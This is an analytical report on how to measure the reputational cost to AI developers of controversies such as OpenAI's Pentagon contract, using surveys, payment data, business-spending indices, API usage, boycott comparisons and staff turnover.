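Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they trust a developer. They can reach people who never had its app, including possible future customers, and can ask former users why they left. A survey could have distinguished Americans who installed Claude because they distrusted OpenAI from those who installed it after seeing Claude's Super Bowl advertisement.

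To measure the effect of one event, researchers need to ask the same question about the developer and its rivals before and after the event. If each survey has 2,000 respondents and about half of them trust the company, the change in trust has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the minimum detectable change is about 4.4 points. Weighting the answers to match the population usually raises that minimum.

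Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed American adults with the polling company Ipsos in the weeks after the contract, asking about their use of AI services but not their trust in them. Ipsos recruits its panelists from randomly chosen addresses, which avoids the bias of a panel recruited through free apps. About 2,000 adults answered on March 3–5, another 2,000 on March 13–15 and 1,000 on April 3–5. Claude was the only service whose use rose significantly, and it barely did so, with a one-sided p-value of 0.045. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. Since the first interviews came after the contract, the survey couldn't have detected an immediate fall in the use of ChatGPT.

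A developer might lose few users even after a clear fall in trust. If trust in OpenAI dropped by 5 percentage points and one in ten of the people who lost trust stopped using ChatGPT, the company would lose users equal to 0.5 percent of the adult population. A survey of 2,000 people could detect the fall in trust but would almost certainly miss the loss of users.

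## Subscriptions, business spending and API usage

Lost trust costs a developer money when customers cancel, spend less or never sign up. Payment records show cancellations more reliably than app data do, since a person can delete ChatGPT from a phone and go on paying $20 a month. They also let a researcher estimate reputational cost in dollars without a share price:

Reputational cost = Σ (counterfactual revenue in month t − actual revenue in month t) × profit margin ÷ (1 + r)^t

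The sum runs over every month in which the loss continues, and r is the monthly discount rate, which gives later losses less weight. The researcher has to subtract sales lost to a government ban, because they reduce revenue, but not fines or repair costs, which don't affect it.

### How long the loss lasts

Suppose a scandal costs a developer $50 million of revenue a month. With a profit margin of 40 percent, it loses $20 million of profit a month. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the total depends almost entirely on when customers come back:

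| Duration of the loss | Present value |
|---|---|
| 2 months | $39 million |
| 1 year | $225 million |
| 5 years | $899 million |
| Permanent | $2 billion |

All four cases look the same in the first two months of data, although the last costs 50 times as much as the first.

Normal customer turnover limits how long the loss from a cancellation can last. Nordqvist (2026) summarises a study of US card payments by the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. They estimate that only 20 to 45 percent of paying customers remain with their AI provider after a year, depending on the provider. Many people who cancel in protest would therefore have left soon anyway. If subscribers leave at a constant rate, cancelling a $20-a-month subscription costs the provider about $130 in discounted future payments at the lower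 retention rate and $250 at the higher one.

The 200,000 cancellations claimed by QuitGPT's organisers would then cost OpenAI between $26 million and $50 million in revenue. The organisers' own figure of $1.5 billion works out at $7,500 per cancellation, or 31 years of payments. An estimate based on OpenAI's valuation will be too high, because the valuation includes the growth investors expect from future customers, most of whom the campaign did not reach. The lower estimate, though, leaves out anyone who chose not to subscribe because of the contract.

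The profit margin in the formula should be the revenue from a customer minus the costs that disappear when that customer leaves, which are mostly computing costs. Using a company's average operating margin instead would count every lost customer as a gain when that margin is negative. Anthropic's was negative in the third quarter, when it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to its securities filing of November 2, 2026. A developer that is short of computing power may lose less than the formula gives, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else.

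### Payment-card panels

Egan and colleagues used anonymized records from Fiserv, a payments company, covering 174 million consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. They kept only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, because the card was then more likely to be that person's main one. This left 82 million consumers, 2.9 percent of whom paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) gives a figure of 4.5 percent for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in October. The market may have grown in those six months, or the two methods may count payers differently.

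The Fiserv study came out six months after its data ended. TechCrunch (2026) reports that data from Indagari, a company that analyses card transactions, arrive with a delay of only two weeks, and that its panel covers about 28 million US consumers. If 2.9 percent of them pay for AI, the panel contains about 800,000 paying customers, and chance would typically change that number by only about 0.1 percent. A loss of 1 percent of customers would therefore be easy to tell from random variation, but it is much harder to know how many customers there would have been without the scandal.

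Card records leave out free users and companies' enterprise accounts. A subscription bought through Apple's App Store generally appears as a payment to Apple, so the records may miss some of the phone users who removed the ChatGPT app. They also don't show why someone cancelled.

The card data show strong growth for Claude in early 2026, but much of it came before OpenAI's Pentagon contract of February 27. TechCrunch reported that Claude gained paying subscribers in record numbers between January and February, and that former subscribers returned in record numbers in February. The New Consumer (2026), using data from another card panel, Consumer Edge, dates the upturn in spending on Claude to around the end of 2025. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports a spike in sign-ups in March and further gains after that. By June, the number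 of paying Claude customers had risen about 75 percent since January, according to Indagari.

Anthropic had told TechCrunch in March that its paid subscriptions had more than doubled that year. The company may have counted subscribers worldwide, while Indagari covers only the United States. Such a large gap between the two growth measures is a reason not to read much into small changes in either.

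OpenAI's published totals are too rounded to show whether it has fewer subscribers because of the contract. On the day of the contract it announced more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026). The article estimates the total at about 35 million in July 2025, which implies growth of roughly 433,000 a week. In mid-2026 PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* still gave the figure as "over 50 million". Four months at the earlier pace would have added about 7.5 million subscribers. "Over 50 million" could mean 50.1 million or 58 million, so the totals are consistent with either a halt in growth or no effect.

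OpenAI was also encouraging people to pay less. Muppidi reported in The Information that the company expected the number of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20 plan, to fall by 80 percent in 2026 as people moved to ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 and carries advertisements. Someone who switches pays 60 percent less without necessarily trusting OpenAI any less. A researcher who tracked only Plus subscriptions would therefore mistake the effect of OpenAI's own pricing for a large boycott.

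YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used email receipts to follow US panelists who had ChatGPT subscriptions on December 31, 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT still subscribed, compared with 72.5 percent of the 2,439 who had also paid for Claude. Of those who had paid for both, 24.7 percent had kept only Claude and 5 percent only ChatGPT.

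The retention gap between the two groups is far too large to be chance. The six months include the Pentagon contract, but YipitData published no comparable figures for the six months before, so the same gap might have existed without the contract. The gap also had little effect on OpenAI's total. People who paid for both services made up only 5.6 percent of the sample, so their lower retention reduced the number of remaining ChatGPT subscribers by about 0.4 percent of the starting group.

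YipitData's retention rates look much higher than those of Egan and colleagues. Its six-month rate of 80.4 percent implies about 65 percent over a year. YipitData treats some subscriptions as active for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation, and acknowledges that it may miss some cancellations. If 65 percent were nevertheless correct, a lost $20 subscriber would be worth about $420 in revenue. According to PNC Bank data cited by CBS News, the average AI subscription lasts seven months, which is closer to the lower retention estimates.

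### Business spending and the Ramp AI Index

Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bills, publishes a monthly index of the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the figures for December and January, and *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (Axios, 2026) gives those for April. The March figures below depend on reading the monthly changes in the Axios article as percentage points.

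| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| March 2026 (calculated) | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |

OpenAI lost only 0.7 points in the two months around the contract, then 2.9 points in April. Businesses may have taken a month to act on their objections, or they may have dropped OpenAI for a product they liked better. From January to April, Anthropic gained 14.9 points while OpenAI lost 3.6, so most of Anthropic's gain cannot have come from businesses that stopped paying OpenAI.

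Kharazian reports that 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January, up from 8 percent a year earlier. These businesses made up about four-fifths of Anthropic's business customers. But Egan and colleagues found that paying for several AI services had become less common among consumers. A consumer who takes up Claude is therefore more likely than a business to drop ChatGPT.

The index counts which companies pay a developer but not how much they spend, a serious limitation that The Decoder describes. A company that cuts its monthly OpenAI bill from $100,000 to $20 still counts as an OpenAI customer. Purchases through a cloud provider such as Amazon may also not appear under the developer's name, and the sample is heavily American.

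This limits what one can conclude from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which found that cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced OpenAI's or Anthropic's adoption. Businesses could have moved most of their work to those models and kept a small American subscription. The same index could miss a reputational loss for the same reason.

PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026) describes a September 2026 dispute in which four large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, limited where their staff could use Anthropic's most advanced models because Anthropic kept usage logs for 30 days. The index would miss this reaction because all four could go on paying Anthropic while sending it less work. Whether this counts as reputational cost is debatable. The customers objected to a term that Anthropic had disclosed,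 much as they might object to a price, but a customer who fully trusted Anthropic with its data would have minded the logs less.

### Usage on OpenRouter

Software developers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their programs send it requests, and they pay by the amount of text it processes. OpenRouter offers many companies' models through a single API and can direct requests according to price and speed. It publishes how many tokens (fragments of text, unrelated to the blockchain tokens described earlier) each model handles. The figures appear quickly, and programmers can change models with little work, so a sudden loss of trust among developers could appear in OpenRouter's data before it reached any company's accounts.

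The OpenRouter figures cited in press coverage of the Pentagon contract came too early to show a reaction to it. On March 1, Axios reported that twelve models were used more than OpenAI's over the previous month. A model from the Chinese developer MiniMax ranked first and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked fifth. Nearly all of that month came before the contract, so OpenAI's weak position was a baseline for measuring any later change.

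Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. If one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs 50 cents, the cheaper one has to process 20 times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Rankings by model can mislead too, because a company whose customers spread their use over five models may rank below a smaller company with one popular model.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter data to study the effects of new model releases, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Google's Gemini. Customers adopted better models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. Some releases took use away from existing models, while others mostly increased total use. A drop in one model's use that appears within days and then persists could therefore result from a scandal or from a rival's release. According to the paper, OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from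 programming tools and apps in which people chat with fictional characters; banks and hospitals might respond to a scandal quite differently.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same service, found that total demand is inelastic, meaning a 10 percent price cut raises use by less than 10 percent. Hobbyists favor cheap models, while companies with important tasks pay high prices for models they consider better. The study suggests that customers will also pay more for a model with a "trust advantage", but its usage data can't separate the effect of trust from that of quality.

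Egan and colleagues, by contrast, found that consumers' choices are quite sensitive to price. Their model also suggests that consumers have become more willing to replace one service with another. The two results are compatible because the OpenRouter result concerns total demand, and people who would keep using AI after a price increase might still change provider.

Price sensitivity matters for measuring reputation because a developer can keep unhappy customers by charging them less. If OpenAI gave a 5 percent discount on $1 billion of yearly sales to prevent cancellations, it would lose $50 million a year, but the loss would show up only in revenue data because customer numbers and token counts would stay the same.

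### Why business customers may react less or later

Many large companies commit in advance to a year or more of spending, so an unhappy customer may have to wait for the contract to end. Suppose a scandal will eventually cost a developer 6 percent of its monthly business revenue, all contracts last 12 months, and renewals are spread evenly over the year. The loss is 0.5 percent after one month and 1.5 percent after three. A study that ended after three months would miss three-quarters of the eventual monthly loss.

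Changing suppliers also takes work, because a company has to test a new model on its own tasks, check its security and retrain staff. How much this matters depends on the product. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian calls the cost of moving between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, "minimal". That may be true for a programmer choosing a coding tool, but a hospital that has built a records system around one model would have more work to do.

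Companies with several suppliers can shift work from one to another without cancelling anything, which makes it easier for them to react quickly to a controversy and harder for outsiders to see that they did. The people who choose a company's supplier usually have to justify the choice by price and performance. An employee who deletes ChatGPT from his own phone over a military contract may have no say in which model his employer buys.

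Surveys of corporate technology buyers can ask about these decisions directly, including plans that haven't yet affected spending. But such buyers are hard to recruit. If two surveys each reach 150 companies and about 40 percent use OpenAI, the smallest change in that share they can reliably detect is about 16 percentage points. Even Epoch AI's much larger survey of the public had a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 3.6 percent of adults for Claude's use in early March. A survey publisher may also own shares in one of the developers, and companies may not follow the spending plans they report.

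### A boycott that faded and one that lasted

Purchase data from other industries are better for estimating what customers would have done without a controversy. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, a large US maker of Latin American food, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and supporters called for a "buycott", in which people buy a product to show approval. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that the boycott dominated social media and press coverage, but that sales rose by 22 percent and the increase disappeared within three weeks.

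If the effect shrank steadily over those weeks, the total gain was about 0.6 percent of Goya's annual sales. Sales rose by 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties, but the first-time buyers there did not keep buying. Heavily Democratic counties showed no comparable fall, though SciTechDaily reports a modest boycott effect there that lasted up to eight weeks. Latino consumers, Goya's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

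The Goya case suggests that online anger is a poor basis for estimating an AI developer's losses. It also raises doubts about how long the people who subscribed to Claude in March 2026 would stay. Indagari's figures for June suggest that Claude kept its gains, unlike Goya, although newer subscribers could have replaced protesters who left.

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite about duration. It used monthly registrations of new Teslas in US counties from March 2020 to April 2025 to test whether sales in Democratic counties changed after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Musk's politics should have affected Democrats most, unlike a lack of new Tesla models, which should have affected buyers of both parties.

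Democrats had already been turning to Tesla faster than Republicans before October 2022, so an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison did not work. Gillingham and colleagues tried two other methods, the first of which extended the earlier trend in a straight line. Before October 2022, the gap in monthly Tesla sales between a wholly Democratic county and a wholly Republican one grew by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. Afterwards it shrank by about 0.05 each month, so the trend changed by 0.2. Sales of other electric and hybrid cars changed by almost the same amount in the opposite direction, which suggests that buyers switched brands.

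Their second method compared Teslas with those other cars within each county. This removes changes in Democrats' general interest in electric vehicles. Before October 2022, the two parties' relative preferences had moved roughly in parallel. Because each lost Tesla sale also adds a sale to the comparison group, they halved the raw difference to avoid counting the effect twice.

The first method gave 1.02 million lost sales, or 67 percent of the Teslas actually sold in that period, and the second gave 1.26 million, or 83 percent. The effect grew over time, and by early 2025 monthly sales would have been about 150 percent higher without it.

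The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Three-quarters of the change in trend in the first method comes from assuming that Democrats' growing preference for Tesla would have continued for another two and a half years. The second method's total implies that Tesla would have sold about 1.1 million cars a year in the United States, when its best year there was about 671,000, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Industry analysts told Axios they were skeptical, while Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced that many cars.

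The Goya controversy began with one set of remarks, whereas Musk went on to fund Republican campaigns and work for the Trump administration. This may explain why the Tesla effect lasted. Similarly, an AI developer may face a longer-lasting effect if it keeps making unpopular decisions than if it signs one unpopular contract.

A researcher could use the Tesla method on OpenAI's Pentagon contract by comparing card payments to OpenAI in Democratic and Republican counties, with payments to Google as the comparison group. New models reach all counties on the same day, so much of their effect would cancel out. Payments to Anthropic would be a bad comparison because the same dispute affected them. The method would still miss any loss of trust that Democrats and Republicans shared, such as a fear of surveillance. The necessary card data exist, but no one appears to have done such a study.

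### #DeleteUber

Uber was still a private company in January 2017, when critics accused it of trying to profit from a protest against Trump's restrictions on immigration. Thousands of people posted the hashtag #DeleteUber. The case resembles OpenAI's, since both companies seemed to take advantage of someone else's stand and both had a rival whose app offered much the same service.

The best figure for the damage came more than two years later, in the prospectus for the company's share listing. Uber (2019) stated that "hundreds of thousands of consumers" had stopped using its service within days, and that bad publicity in 2017 had significantly affected its position in the US and Canadian ride market. A prospectus is a fairly credible source because a company can face lawsuits if it hides important risks, though the same threat encourages it to list every conceivable problem.

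Lyft, Uber's main US rival, provided 22.8 million rides in February 2017, according to The Next Web's *Lyft’s user numbers soared after #DeleteUber* (2017). This was 137 percent more than a year earlier, but Lyft had been growing before the #DeleteUber campaign, so the increase does not measure Uber's loss.

Uber's decline also had many causes. Later in 2017 it faced allegations of sexual harassment, a lawsuit from the driverless-car company Waymo and the disclosure of a data breach. By 2018 it blamed its falling market position partly on competitors' discounts. Morning Consult's *As Ex-CEO Kalanick Withdraws Further, Uber Proves Resilient Among Consumers* (January 2018) found that consumers' opinion of Uber had held up well despite the scandals. A company can evidently lose customers to a rival while most people's opinion of it changes little, perhaps because the customers who leave are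 a small and unusually active group.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own losses

Anthropic published an estimate of lost business much sooner than Uber did, because it needed one in court. On March 9, 2026 it sued to overturn its designation by the Pentagon as a supply-chain risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the finance chief, Krishna Rao, who told the court that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Work for the Pentagon itself accounted for only hundreds of millions. TechRound puts the upper estimate at $5 billion, about as much as Anthropic had earned since it began selling its technology in 2023.

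Only part of this would be reputational cost:

| Lost business | Reason | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to the Pentagon | Government order | Legal |
| Contractors' use of Claude on defence contracts | Formal designation | Legal |
| Contractors' other use of Claude | Fear of a wider ban | Unclear |
| Customers who think less of Anthropic | Their own choice | Reputational |

The third row is probably the largest. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that contractors would have to end all commercial ties with Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) reports that most legal experts thought the law did not support this. Rao's estimate allowed for how likely each customer was to "take a maximal reading" of the government's actions. He warned that Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from contractors and other firms that depend on Pentagon approvals, according to Domain-b's *Anthropic sues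 to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*.

The designation covered only defence contracts, so a contractor that dropped Claude for all its work would be doing so by choice. But it might trust Anthropic as much as before and fear the government, which would make the loss closer to a legal one. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that customers' behavior reflected "deep distrust and a growing fear of associating with Anthropic". TechRound reports that some customers had paused negotiations, cancelled meetings or demanded escape clauses. An escape clause suggests fear of a future ban more than distrust, because a customer who doubted Anthropic's honesty would have little reason to sign. Anthropic's published figures don't separate these motives, so the reputational part of the loss could be from almost nothing to over $4 billion.

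The estimate is also a forecast that Anthropic made as a plaintiff, five days after the formal designation. Anthropic had to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm, so it had a reason to stress the worst case.

Company accounts can show what happened next because they include all customers and payments. However, they arrive weeks after a quarter ends and usually don't explain why revenue changed. OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, and comparing its reported revenue with its targets is no substitute. EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* cites a report that OpenAI had missed several revenue goals in 2026, but a company can miss a goal because the goal was too ambitious. Published figures for its 2026 revenue target also range from $25 billion to about $30 billion, a gap roughly 100 to 190 times as large as the revenue from the cancellations QuitGPT claimed.

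Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2 filing, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, which implies revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation.

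This growth rules out a collapse, but Anthropic may still have lost some revenue. If the dispute cost it $1 billion in the second quarter, its revenue would have grown by about 165 percent without the dispute, instead of 144 percent. Nobody could have predicted its growth accurately enough to notice that difference.

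## Hiring, resignations and pay

Employees may react more strongly than customers to a broken safety promise, since some took the job because of that promise. They also tend to learn about the breach before the public does, and rivals are eager to hire them.

Losing a few researchers can cost more than losing many users. Few people know how to improve the most advanced models, and Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for these people pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. If a handful of departures delayed a new model by one week, and that model would have added 10 percent to OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion, the delay would cost about $96 million in revenue. That is two to four times what OpenAI would lose from the 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers claimed.

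AI agents may be making experienced staff harder to replace. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention limited how much of the agents' output Anthropic could use.

### Four measures of staff trust

The monthly departure rate is the number of people who leave in a month divided by the average number employed. At 12 large technology companies, about 9 percent of engineers and 13 percent of sales and design staff leave each year, according to SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers. *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, put the company's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026. If 1 percent of them leave in a normal month, that is 30 people, and chance typically changes the number by five or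 six. A scandal would have to increase departures by about 15 in a month, or 50 percent, before a researcher could reliably detect it.

The ratio of moves between two companies is the number of people who go from A to B divided by the number who go from B to A. It depends heavily on the companies' sizes. If A has four times as many engineers as B and all of them are equally likely to switch, the ratio is 4 to 1 even if they trust both companies equally. A change in the ratio after a scandal is therefore more informative than its level.

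The offer acceptance rate is the share of job offers that candidates accept. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) gives Anthropic's rate as 88 percent for technical jobs and 95 percent for sales and marketing. With 200 technical offers before a scandal and 200 after it, the smallest reliably detectable fall is about 9 percentage points. The rate also excludes people who think too little of the company to apply.

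The pay premium is the extra pay a distrusted employer must offer to hire and keep the same people. It is the only one of these measures expressed in dollars.

### Converting a pay premium into an annual cost

The calculation needs the number of staff, their average pay and the premium:

Annual reputational cost = staff × average annual pay × pay premium + cost of replacing extra leavers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and engineers who earn an average of $2 million a year, including shares. In the year after it breaks a safety promise, its offers for comparable jobs rise by 10 percent while its rivals' offers rise by 4 percent, so a difference-in-differences estimate of the premium is 6 percentage points. Raising everyone's pay by that much costs $120 million a year. If 20 extra people leave anyway and each costs $1 million to replace, the total is $140 million.

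The cost starts much lower if the developer pays the premium only to new staff. If 300 people join evenly over the year, they work an average of half the year, and the premium costs $18 million. The cost then grows as better-paid newcomers replace existing employees. A researcher should add the replacement cost only for people who left despite any pay rise, because including it for departures that higher pay prevented would count the same distrust twice.

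A permanent premium of $120 million a year has a present value of $1 billion at the discount rate of 1 percent a month used for lost subscriptions. That is less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's November valuation, so no study of share prices could detect it.

Job offer acceptance rates offer another way to estimate the premium. If acceptance drops from 88 to 85 percent, and each extra 1 percent of pay raises it by half a percentage point, the developer has to pay 6 percent more to get back to 88 percent.

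Paying staff in shares makes both estimates difficult. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) puts typical share packages for senior AI leaders at fast-growing companies at $4 million to $15 million. A recruit who accepts $10 million of shares at the price of the last funding round may privately expect them to be worth $20 million. A developer could lose its recruits' trust and still hire them on the same terms, because they expect the shares to rise enough to compensate for their concerns.

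Research on other industries suggests that such premiums exist. In *The Scandal Effect* (2016), Groysberg, Lin and colleagues found that executives who had once worked for a company involved in a scandal earned nearly 4 percent less than their peers, even when they had no part in it. Candidates who foresee this should want higher pay in advance. If a recruit sees a 10 percent chance of a scandal that would cut her pay by 4 percent for ten years, her expected loss is 4 percent of one year's pay, or about 1.3 percent a year over a three-year stay. Career worries alone would not explain a premium of 6 percent. They may matter even less in AI, where rivals compete for people leaving controversial employers.

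In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) tested recruits' preferences directly by advertising short jobs on online marketplaces. Workers who read about the employer's social responsibility asked for less pay than those who did not, and the difference was largest among the best performers. If AI researchers behave similarly, a developer that loses its good reputation will have to offer higher pay, especially to the best researchers. However, choices about a few hours of freelance work are weak evidence of how people choose a career.

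In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, Choi and Gipper (2024) linked US census records to fraud cases. Employees of the fraudulent companies lost wages and left more often than employees of similar companies. Many of those who left probably had no choice, because companies shrink after a fraud comes to light. Departures after a scandal measure lost trust only if the company still wanted those people to stay.

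### Resignations over safety and military work

Few people have publicly tied their resignation from a frontier developer to concerns about safety or military work. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter warning that the world was in peril. The same month, former xAI employees anonymously told The Verge that the company neglected safety.

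OpenAI's Pentagon contract led to one prominent resignation within about a week. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski left on "principle". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), she thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human approval. Hers is the clearest case of reputational loss among these resignations because she objected to a specific decision by her employer.

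Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention but is harder to classify. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. His complaint was mostly about the industry, and no rival gained from his resignation because he left the industry.

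Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and its employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six. Leaving then cost him money, which makes his stated reason more credible than that of someone who resigns just after collecting shares. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI.

At the rates SignalFire found in large technology companies, a company with 3,000 employees loses 270 to 390 people a year. The resignations of Sharma and Coxon make up less than 1 percent of that. Even if ten others left quietly for every one who spoke out, the total would be 22 people, or 6 to 8 percent of a normal year's departures. 22 exits spread over several months would not be detectable in the departure rate.

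Far more employees protest than resign. Curi reports that over 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". After Coxon left, several of his former colleagues endorsed his concerns and stayed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Stanciuc, but also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

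Protests can impose a cost on a developer even when nobody resigns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI towards accepting regulation, while the company attributed its positions to what it saw in its own technology. If OpenAI did give up something valuable to keep its researchers, their distrust had a cost that a count of resignations would not include. Such a count should also exclude the three employees OpenAI dismissed on October 1, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

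### Retention and moves between developers

The most recent figures on staff moves come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each developer hired for every one who left, and how much its research and engineering staff grew.

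| Developer | Hires per departure | Period | Average annual staff growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

Hires per departure mostly reflect how fast a company is growing. If two companies with 100 employees each lose ten people in a year, and one hires 160 while the other hires 20, their ratios are 16 and 2 although their staff are equally likely to leave. A rough estimate combining the ratios with the growth rates suggests that Anthropic lost about 4 percent of its average research and engineering headcount in a year and OpenAI about 14 percent. OpenAI still looks worse, but by a factor of three or four. The estimate is rough partly because the growth rates cover several years while the ratios cover one.

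Both ratios also predate OpenAI's Pentagon contract and Coxon's resignation. They could serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of either event, but nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the months afterwards.

Sources give very different ratios. OODA Loop, a technology news site, cites SignalFire data from 2025 in which Anthropic hired only 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, and OpenAI 2.18. If Anthropic's engineering staff grew by 152 percent that year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that it lost 90 percent as many engineers as it had at the start of the year. That is hard to believe of a company known for keeping its staff, so the two sources must define engineers, hires or departures differently.

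Fast growth also makes employee tenure a poor measure of loyalty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* cites an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half of Anthropic's employees have worked there for less than about nine months. A company that grows by 152 percent a year doubles in nine months, so half its staff would be that new even if nobody had ever left.

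The best-known retention figures are now out of date. SignalFire (2025) calculated the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, says that the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly departure rate |
|---|---|---|
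| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The same report found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. This imbalance may not be due to lost trust in OpenAI, even though the data cover 2023 and 2024, when its board dismissed Altman and several safety researchers left. The ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was even higher, at nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, and DeepMind had no comparable crisis. Anthropic's appeal as a fast-growing start-up could explain much of both ratios.

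SignalFire took its retention figures from self-reported LinkedIn profiles, which many people update late. If 45 people rather than the usual 30 leave a developer in the month of a scandal, but only two-thirds of them have updated their profiles when a researcher collects the data, the month looks normal. Noncompete agreements can delay the evidence further. Fortune (2025) reports that some DeepMind staff have agreements that bar them from working for a rival for six to 12 months, so someone who left in March over a broken promise might not appear at another developer until the following year.

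Job titles cause mistakes too. Kalinowski was a "member of technical staff", a title that Zeki counts among research and advanced engineering jobs. After she resigned, OpenAI insisted that she was not a researcher and had handled hardware and operations. A dataset based on titles could record her departure as the loss of a researcher.

Reorganisations can be miscounted as hiring. According to Zeki, DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's staff as new hires, the starting ratio is too high and the decline is overstated.

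A two-year retention rate is also slow to respond. Coxon joined Anthropic around May 2026, so his departure will not affect its two-year rate until 2028.

### Other reasons to leave or stay

Money explains many moves that might otherwise look like protests. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for rivals' cash offers and for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. They also mentioned low morale and frustration with Google's position in AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that people were returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, mainly for "insane packages". Better access to computing power may also have attracted them.

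New companies also draw people away. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three prominent colleagues to found Discovery Loop. Investors had already valued David Silver's start-up at $5.1 billion; Silver is another former DeepMind researcher. With such sums on offer, a researcher may leave even an employer she trusts.

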